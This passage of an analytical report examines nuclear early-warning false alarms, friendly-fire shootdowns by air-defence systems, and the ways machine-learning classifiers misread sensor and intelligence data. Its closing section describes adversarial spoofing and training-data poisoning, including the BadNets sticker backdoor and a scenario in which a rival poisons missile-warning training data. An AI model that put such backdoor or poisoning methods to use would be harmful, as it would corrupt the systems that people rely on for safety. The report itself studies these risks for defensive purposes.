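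The date affects how dangerous the call seems. On 3 June the officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. If Gates's account is broadly right, Brzezinski still believed the attack was real after some or all of them had rejected it, because he depended on one person's phone calls. He was about to call the president, but the president would still have had to hear from NORAD and decide what to do.

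### The Oko satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. The warning came from Oko, a network of infrared satellites that had entered service the year before. The computers gave the report their highest reliability rating.

To reduce false alarms, Oko's satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space instead of the bright surface of the Earth. But that night, a few days after the autumn equinox, the sun, high clouds and a satellite lined up so that sunlight reflected off the clouds into the sensor from the area it was watching for missiles.

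Accounts of the night describe no change in the readiness of Soviet forces. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors within minutes. In interviews after the Cold War, he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that operators checking the satellite's images could not see a missile. He admitted that he had not been certain. Ground radars could not confirm his judgement until missiles would have come over their horizon, and none appeared.

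Many popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. His decision was difficult and came at a dangerous time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and some Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike. If he had reported the attack as real, the General Staff would have received the warning with a trained officer's endorsement.

Podvig, the specialist on Russian nuclear forces, considers this version too simple. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his report was one input to a longer process in which senior commanders would have looked for radar confirmation. It is therefore unlikely that his decision alone prevented a launch. It is less clear what the leadership would have done if the satellite warning had been confirmed and they had only a few minutes to wait for the radars. Much of the story also depends on Petrov's own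 recollections.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar near Murmansk detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. Its early flight resembled that of a Trident, an American missile launched from submarines. Russian planners had long worried that an attack might begin with a single missile exploding at high altitude to blind their radars, so a lone rocket did not rule out an attack.

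The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks in advance. The radar measured the rocket correctly, and the false alarm occurred because nobody had passed Norway's notice on to the radar crew.

The warning went up the chain of command. The next day, President Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase connects the president to his military commanders and lets him authorise a launch. Russian officers tracked the rocket for some minutes until they could see that it was heading away from Russia, towards the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. There was also no sign of a wider American attack.

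Writers who consider this one of the closest calls on record stress that, for the first time, a nuclear state's leader had a live warning and the means to respond in front of him. Podvig and others think the danger has been exaggerated. Opening the briefcase prepares the system for a decision, but doesn't show that Yeltsin came close to making one. Russia and the United States were also on fairly good terms. Yeltsin's announcement is weak evidence because he had political reasons to show that he was in command while his army was struggling in Chechnya. The sceptics probably have the better case on how close Russia came to launching, although the false warning seems to have travelled further up the chain of command than any American one.

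### How close did the alarms come to war?

Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They reasoned that machines had produced the false information but people had corrected it, so "in a real sense the total system worked properly". Senior civilian and military leaders also controlled the many further steps between starting the bombers' engines and an attack. Bartholomew similarly told the secretary of state that the computer worked like a burglar alarm and had no direct role in a decision to retaliate.

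Sagan drew a much less comforting lesson in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to one, an organisation can run a complex system very safely if it has backups, trains its people well and learns from its mistakes. According to the other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, a serious accident will happen sooner or later if the parts of a complicated system affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw and trouble spreads too quickly for people to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal". Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding parts that can fail. Sagan concluded that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better than he had expected.

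The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the point about safety devices. The November 1979 alarm came from a test of the warning software. The first alarm in June 1980 involved a message sent only to check that the lines were working, and the second happened because engineers were trying to find the cause of the first.

Sagan also argued that the organisations learned too little. In the National Security Archive's summary of his view, officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and were reluctant to admit that parts of the command system were badly designed. After the November 1979 false alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records, test data entered the live system twice in two days. On 5 March a computer at a new radar station mistook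 a simulated target for a real one. On 6 March a wrongly set switch at a ground station in Australia sent out test data as real. Officers recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted. NORAD had learned how to catch this kind of error, though not how to prevent it. For the second test, it had briefed everyone involved 72 hours in advance and kept an open telephone line to them.

There was also some resistance to outside scrutiny. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy* includes a 1980 memo from Brzezinski's files whose writer opposed a study of the warning system, saying it would turn the system into "a circus or analysts' amusement park". The State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off in November because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

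Sagan's most important objection is that the outcome depended partly on luck. If a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests, the sensors might have detected real launches. During a crisis, officers might have been more willing to believe the warning and send the bombers into the air. Something similar had already happened on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. Sagan found that a test tape of such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Officers learned that the warning was false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

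Hart and Goldwater were more concerned than their best-known sentence suggests. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided the June data were false, and wondered whether those officers could have handled a real attack after a burst of false data. They also expected more false alerts.

The senators were right about June 1980, when the question of whether to launch never reached anyone who could order it. But two peacetime alarms with working sensors can't show how officers would perform in a crisis. Sagan has strong evidence of how often similar errors recurred, but much weaker evidence of how likely any of them was to lead to war, because no American alarm got far enough to test the later safeguards.

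### What exposed the errors

In both NORAD incidents, the strongest evidence against an attack was that working sensors had detected no missiles. This check took longer when a sensor itself was wrong. At Mount Hebo, the officers waited for a second radar, and Petrov had to report before the Soviet radars could have detected anything.

An implausible pattern of attack helped officers recognise the false alarms of June 1980 and 1983, but this clue is not always reliable. The November 1979 scenario looked plausible because its designers meant it to resemble a real attack, and in 1995 a single rocket worried the Russians because it might have been the start of one. Officers who dismiss any warning that looks odd could also miss a real attack that was planned to look odd.

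In June 1980, a faulty circuit sent different numbers to different places, and the disagreement between displays revealed the error. In November 1979, the command posts all received the same false attack data, so comparing NORAD's figures across posts would not have revealed the mistake.

Low political tension made the alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1995 easier to doubt. In June 1980, relations were poor after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but there was no immediate crisis. The political situation made an attack seem more believable only in 1983, when Petrov had to rely on the small number of missiles reported and his doubts about the satellites.

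| Incident | What the system showed | Cause | What forces did | What exposed the error | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Missile attack over the horizon | Radar echoes from the moon | No movement described | Khrushchev's presence in New York | Short; exact time unclear |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | One submarine missile | Probably a falling rocket body | No movement described | No second radar track; impact time passing | Minutes |
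| NORAD, November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Simulated attack in the live system | Fighters and command aircraft took off; nuclear alert disputed | No detections by satellites or radars | Under 6 to 8 minutes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Changing numbers, such as 2 and 200 | Faulty circuit turning zeros into 2s | Bomber crews started engines; Pacific command aircraft took off on 3 June | No detections; random numbers; displays that disagreed | Minutes; about half an hour to close on 3 June |
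| Oko, September 1983 | Five missiles | Sunlight on high clouds | No movement described | Too few missiles; doubts about the system; later, no radar detections | Minutes, before radar could confirm |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One possible Trident missile | Research rocket; launch notice not passed on | Yeltsin's briefcase reportedly activated | Path away from Russia; no wider attack | Minutes |

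## What happened when air defences fired at the wrong aircraft?

None of these false warnings of nuclear attack led anyone to fire. Air-defence crews, however, have destroyed the wrong aircraft several times. They have less time to recognise an error and can often fire without asking anyone outside their unit. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of these cases almost second by second. The cases show how a country reacts when someone else's error kills its people.

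### How a crew decides what is on the radar

A computer combines an air-defence radar's successive echoes from an object into a numbered track. The track gives the object's position, course, speed and altitude, but rarely its identity.

Crews can also question the aircraft by radio. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Military aircraft can reply in several modes, including Mode III, which airliners also use, and an encrypted mode that only friendly forces can answer. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, and airliners don't have the encrypted mode.

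Crews can also judge an aircraft by its behaviour, such as whether it is descending towards them, keeping to an airline route or answering voice calls, but many of these clues are ambiguous. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and an Airbus climbed at 350 to 370, so crews could not tell them apart by speed alone. Iranian military aircraft also used every kind of IFF code and sometimes followed airline routes.

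How much a person decides depends on the engagement mode. In manual mode, an operator picks the target and orders the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies and ranks the tracks and proposes a shot, but nothing fires until a person approves. In automatic mode, the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. One ship can use several modes at once. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the captain turned a key to fire the long-range missiles, while the crew had set the rapid-fire gun used for last-ditch defence to automatic, with a "hold fire" setting to restrain it.

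### Iran Air flight 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons control, and its tapes gave investigators a precise record of the flight. The airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor and sent only its assigned Mode III transponder code. But the crew told the ship's captain, William Rogers, that an F-14 was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

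The F-14 label came from a separate IFF display. Its operator had to set by hand the distance at which it picked up replies. He set it over Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The display then briefly showed a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never recorded the code for the airliner, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send it.

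Nobody has fully explained the report that the aircraft was descending. It came mainly from a petty officer who kept calling out the target's range and altitude, eventually shouting them, although his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress is so sure of what is happening that he rejects data that don't fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his console, and Rogers was watching a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

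Some later analysts have suggested that a reused track number contributed to the mistake. Aegis first listed the airliner as track 4474, then as 4131, and 4474 soon referred to another aircraft 110 miles away. Anyone who called up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's data. The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that Vincennes later reported for its target, while the airliner was flying at about 380. But the tapes put the other aircraft at 11,900 feet about two minutes before the missiles hit, well above the 7,800 feet that Vincennes reported. The investigators also could not recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had called up on their consoles. The reused number may therefore explain the false speed, but it explains the reported descent less well.

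The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same airliner, but its captain judged the aircraft harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and he had detected no fighter radar. Some of his crew took it for a regular airline flight. However, Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft wasn't heading towards it.

Rogers had about four minutes from learning of the aircraft to deciding to fire. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The flight had left 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable on the ship.

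The crew's experience also gave them a misleading idea of which aircraft to expect. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic centre in Oman in a single week, and Bandar Abbas had ten scheduled that day. An officer judging by past challenges would have expected a fighter, even though an airliner was more likely given all the traffic.

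The Navy had also become quicker to shoot. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The Navy then issued new rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing, which in effect lowered its alarm threshold.

The senior officers reviewing the case disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14, and he argued that it could have attacked even at 13,000 feet. If Crowe was right, the main fault lay in a procedure that treated an unknown aircraft as an enemy until someone proved otherwise.

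His argument doesn't fit well with what Rogers did. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but held off because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. He was evidently still weighing the evidence, so a correct report that the aircraft was climbing could well have changed his mind. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

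### Why Iran saw intent

Iran's government maintained that the United States had shot down the airliner deliberately. Iranian officials could point out that the flight was scheduled and on a known route, and that the ship had the most advanced air-defence system in the American fleet. American forces also initially reported that they had shot down an F-14. The regional naval command confirmed the "kill" of a fighter about half an hour after the shot, and nearly eight hours after it was still reporting a "probable F-14", while noting that flight 655 was overdue.

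Washington's later conduct did little to change Iran's view of the shootdown. President Reagan expressed deep regret, but Crowe's review held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a battle. The investigators found that the ship's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and that the ship sent more than half of them on a military frequency. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that Vincennes had been inside Iranian territorial waters, although the ship had told the aircraft it was in international waters. Rogers later received a medal for his service as captain.

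Neither side could check the other's evidence, because the investigators didn't have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage and the Pentagon removed most of the rules of engagement from its published report. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

Iran did not retaliate with an open military attack. Two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq, and several historians think the shooting helped persuade its leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, Iran mistook an error for a threat and backed down. But Iran was exhausted and much weaker than the United States, so its restraint is poor evidence of how a strong state would act on the same belief.

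### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Aboard the USS Vincennes, people misread correct data from the computer. In the two 2003 shootings by Patriot, an American ground-based system that can shoot down both aircraft and missiles, the computer made the first error.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rule was based on missiles worldwide and was so broad that a returning aircraft could fit it. The board thought the rule should have been tailored to the threat from Iraq.

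The Tornado had not answered the IFF signal, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to identify false alarms. They had followed the procedure, so it is hard to call their decision the main cause.

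On 2 April Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018) the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that interference between Patriot radars may have created the false track. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend to fire, and did not realise that the system, which was in automatic mode, would fire once they were ready.

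The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained in 2005 why such a rare fault could still kill people. With about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units, there were millions of chances for a battery to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Iraq had few missiles to fire, and Patriot engaged nine of them. The other two of its eleven targets were friendly aircraft. The Army later changed the system and its procedures.

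Britain treated the Tornado's loss as an accident between allies, and its inquiry made recommendations without accusing anyone of acting deliberately. That same month, however, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar because he believed it was Iraqi. The missile hit the radar but hurt nobody. The pilot knew only that something was targeting him, and an enemy pilot in his position would have had even less reason to suspect a mistake.

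### Ukraine International flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air-defence crews expected the United States to strike back.

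In their final report of March 2021, Iran's accident investigators blamed a chain of errors. The crew had moved the unit without realigning its radar with north, so the bearings it displayed were about 107 degrees off. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the approval the rules required. Iran had also kept its airspace open to airliners while its air defences were on high alert.

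If this account is right, the radar worked, but the crew had set it up wrongly and the operator then broke the rule that should have caught the error. However, Iran was investigating its own armed forces and controlled nearly all the evidence. A Canadian government forensic team concluded in June 2021 that Iran's explanation was misleading and left out the responsibility of senior officials. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

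Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted that its forces had fired by mistake. The admission set off protests in Tehran. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had already said the day after the crash that the shooting might well have been unintentional. Canada, Ukraine, Britain and Sweden, which had all lost citizens, demanded compensation and a full explanation, and in 2023 they took Iran to the International Court of Justice. None of them used force. They were not fighting Iran and had little reason to think it would want to kill their citizens.

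### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Another Aegis ship, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The two airmen ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the ships.

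This time the crew did have poor information. The data link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly. The IFF equipment had intermittent faults, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. Until shortly before it fired, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The Navy later found the IFF fault on other ships too. Since the incident, it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

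The faults help explain why two jets on their way to land appeared as "unknown", but not why nobody stopped the engagement. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that the crew wrongly believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

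The ship had also had little practice with its carrier strike group. It had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to poor joint training, weak cohesion and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. It omits the equipment faults, which are prominent in the full investigation.

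The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain more strictly than it had judged Rogers. In 1988 investigators asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to the captain, called his decision to shoot "neither responsible nor prudent", and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025. Rogers might have failed the same test, because the correct altitude was on the console of the officer beside him.

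### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, early in the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command called it an apparent friendly-fire incident and attributed it to Kuwaiti air defences, which many people took to mean a ground-based system such as Patriot.

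Later reports pointed to a fighter instead. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, cites unnamed sources who said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this at the time. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service counts all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, but this classification does not explain how the mistake happened.

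Without an inquiry's findings, this cannot be called a failure of automation. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the cause could be anything from a faulty IFF signal to a missing warning that American jets were in the area. The pressure to shoot is easier to establish, because a force that has just failed to stop a deadly drone has good reason to fire on weaker evidence. In the same early days of the war, a drone killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait, and an Army investigation found that it had evaded the defences, according to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026).

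The losses do not seem to have disrupted the campaign. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reports that one of the pilots was flying over Iran about a month later when a surface-to-air missile hit his aircraft.

| Case | Machine error | Human error | Faulty procedure | Response to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | None in the radar data; IFF display easy to misuse | Crew reported a descent; adviser didn't check | Unknown aircraft assumed hostile; vague warnings | Iran called it deliberate and sued |
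| British Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile; its own IFF probably failed | Crew trusted the classification | Overly broad rule; battery poorly connected | Britain held an inquiry and treated it as an accident |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | False ballistic missile track | Officer did not expect the launchers to fire | Automatic mode left on | US investigation |
| Flight 752, 2020 | None established | Radar not realigned; operator fired without approval | Airspace left open | Legal action and demands for compensation |
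| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Faults in IFF and data link | Crew thought all jets had landed; no prompt cease-fire | Little joint training; faults not reported | Captain removed; equipment repairs and retraining |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | US called it apparent friendly fire |

### When the other side is an enemy

Most of these shots hit allies, civilians or the shooter's own side. Allies can exchange radar tapes and codes, and each starts out believing the other meant no harm. Of the cases in the table, only flight 655 involved two states that were already fighting each other, and Iran concluded that the attack was intentional. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence of how crews make such errors, but much weaker evidence of whether an enemy would retaliate for one.

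Shooting down a friendly aircraft can still raise tensions with an enemy if the enemy is blamed. In September 2018, Syrian air defences trying to hit Israeli jets shot down a Russian surveillance aircraft, killing 15 people. Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel, saying its jets had used the Russian aircraft as cover, and Russia then sent Syria more advanced missiles. In February 2019, during an air battle with Pakistan, an Indian missile brought down an Indian helicopter. India did not publicly admit the mistake for months. If its leaders had thought at the time that Pakistan had destroyed the helicopter, they would have had another reason to strike.

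More recently, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, possibly because of friendly fire. Its pilot was rescued. According to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*, Iran's military said another American F-16 had shot it down by mistake, and an Iranian news agency withdrew its claim that Iran was responsible. President Trump said the aircraft might have been hit or had a mechanical problem. Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Central Command was investigating whether friendly fire was the cause.

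The cause of the F-16's loss could matter a great deal. In June, after a drone hit an American Apache helicopter near Oman, the United States responded with a wave of strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Arab News. Iran therefore had a strong motive to blame American error for the F-16, whether or not that was the cause, and American officials had reason to distrust the claim. It is even rarer for one nuclear-armed rival's weapon to land on the other's territory by mistake, as an Indian BrahMos missile did in Pakistan in 2022.

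## How does machine learning misread sensor and intelligence data?

The software in most of these cases followed rules written by engineers. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado, for example, had matched the aircraft to an overly broad description of a missile. Armed forces hope that models trained on examples will make fewer such mistakes, but these models also fail in different ways. Researchers have measured those failures mostly on public image datasets, because test results for operational warning systems are not public.

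### Systems in service and systems on paper

Early warning in the United States still relies mainly on "classic" AI, which follows programmed rules, to combine data from several command centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, who thought the government was probably exploring machine learning too. But much of the equipment was too old to run it, and the participants knew of no official process for judging whether a proposed use was safe.

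The best-documented project is a filter for false missile tracks. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that US Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Northrop Grumman's software analyses features such as an object's motion, speed and altitude, and removes tracks that look false before an operator has to deal with them. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one.

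The strength of that result depends on how many of the tracks were real, which the Space Force announcement does not state. If the proportion of real tracks matched that of the live system, the study included only about 83 real events. A filter that wrongly discarded 1 real event in 30 would still have a 6% chance of keeping all 83. Even a filter that discarded no real events would leave 240 false tracks for every real one. Operators already dismiss nearly all of these tracks long before anyone calls a conference, so the filter would mainly save them work.

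The Space Force expected to accept the software for operations by March 2025, but its current status is unclear. *Ground Systems*, an undated Northrop Grumman web page, calls it a "concept" and claims a 70% cut. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described the software's benefits as conditional on success.

Agahi also describes a newer project at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The unit announced plans in September 2026 for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss. Chinese military researchers have published designs with a similar aim, but it is not known whether China uses any of them.

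AI is much better established in conventional targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the system to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them.

### How a trained classifier goes wrong

To train a classifier, engineers give it examples that people have labelled as, say, "missile" or "sunlight". The software scores each example, compares the score with the label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds it can sort the examples well. But the engineers don't specify which features it should use, so it may rely on any feature that happened to separate the two groups in the training data.

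Northrop's filter learns from the recorded tracks of real satellites. Those records can include missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars, but not a large nuclear attack on North America, because there has never been one. Engineers would have to simulate one, guessing how many missiles an enemy would fire and in what order, and a classifier trained on the simulation could learn those guesses as facts. It might then give a low score to a real attack that looked different. It could also give a high score to a false one. The false attack of November 1979 was a simulation, so a classifier trained on similar scenarios would probably have given it a very high score.

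Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained classifiers only on simulated radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle and tested them on real images. Differences between the two made it hard for the classifiers to learn anything that carried over. By altering the training images and combining several models, the researchers eventually reached over 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but they could check their results against real images of the same vehicles, and no such check is possible for a simulated nuclear attack.

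Real training data can also go out of date or leave out important conditions, a problem called distribution shift. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows how this could affect a warning satellite. A classifier trained only on data from the spring and summer would have had no examples of sunlight reflecting off high clouds at the angles that occur around the autumn equinox. The glare would have looked more like a rocket motor than like anything labelled harmless in the training data, so the classifier would probably have reported a missile.

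Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested a similar change in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. One task is to sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, including schools and military facilities. A model trained on images from before 2013 classified about 60% of other images from the same period correctly. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy fell to 53%, and on those from Africa it was only 32%. An analyst working on Africa who relied on the overall figure would have trusted the model far too much.

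Weather and camouflage also reduce accuracy in the field. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old, and the current version may well do better. A Ukrainian drone developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

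A wrong answer would do less harm if the classifier gave it a low score, but classifiers are often overconfident. Many produce a raw score for each category and convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

share for a category = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all categories

Suppose an object gets raw scores of 8 for "missile", 3 for "sunlight" and 1 for "aircraft". The formula gives "missile" 99%. This means only that "missile" scored well above the other two options, because the shares must add up to 100% even if the object is something else, such as a burning gas pipeline.

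*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared the confidence percentages that neural networks give with their answers to how often those answers were right. For one network sorting photographs into 100 categories, the two differed by about 17 percentage points on average, and a simple correction cut the gap to about 1 point. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that such corrections work much less well when the data change. An operator therefore has the least reason to trust the percentage when the situation is new.

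The score also depends on the proportion of real and false tracks in the training data. Training a classifier on equal numbers of each in effect builds in the assumption that half of all tracks are real. If there are actually 1,200 false tracks for every real one, a track that scores 99% has only about an 8% chance of being a real missile.

### Spoofing and poisoned data

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose, for example by feeding a sensor false signals. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) attached small light bulbs to a board in a pattern calculated to mislead a detector. When people held the board, the detector's average precision, which reflects both missed people and false detections, dropped by 34%. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 15%, so the pattern did more than cover the person.

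Misleading a missile-warning satellite would be harder. From about 36,000 kilometres away, a rocket motor appears as a small, very bright spot, which leaves little room for a fine pattern, and its heat is hard to hide. The attacker would also have to know or guess how the classifier works. However, an attacker who wanted to cause a false alarm would not need to hide anything. Hot fires that brightened and moved like a rocket motor might be enough, though other sensors could still expose them.

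An attacker can poison a model by tampering with the data it learns from. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added road-sign images with a small sticker and a false label to a classifier's training data. The classifier worked normally on ordinary signs but misread more than 90% of stop signs that had the sticker as speed-limit signs. A standard accuracy test would have missed the fault because its images would not have included the sticker.

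Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought the risk of poisoning was still high, partly because methods for inspecting a model's workings were immature. Warning systems are unusually vulnerable because many of their training examples of missile launches come from a rival's own tests. The rival could poison this data without breaking into a computer, by giving its test missiles a distinctive flight pattern and using a different one in war. There is no public evidence that any country has done this.

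### When fusion hides a disagreement

Fusion means combining data from several sensors into one assessment. It can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep a system working if one fails. But it can also spread a single bad input to every display.

Suppose a fusion model starts from even odds of an attack, and a fault in the satellite's data raises the odds to 400 to 1. The radar has had time to detect the missiles but has found nothing. The model has learned to treat that as fairly weak evidence against an attack, so it divides the odds by 7, to about 57 to 1, and every command post's screen shows a 98% chance of attack. Under dual phenomenology, officers would reject the same warning because the radar had not confirmed it. With the fusion model, they also could not find the error by comparing displays, as they did in June 1980, because all the displays would show the same number.

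China may be moving towards this kind of system. Its infrared satellites and large warning radars give it the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably does not apply the rule. They cite Chinese military studies of models that merge measurements from several sensors into one assessment, and analysts who expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones without slowing a counterstrike. The Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch that counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes.

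Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections. More recently, a Rocket Force research official won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. But researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and a writer in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

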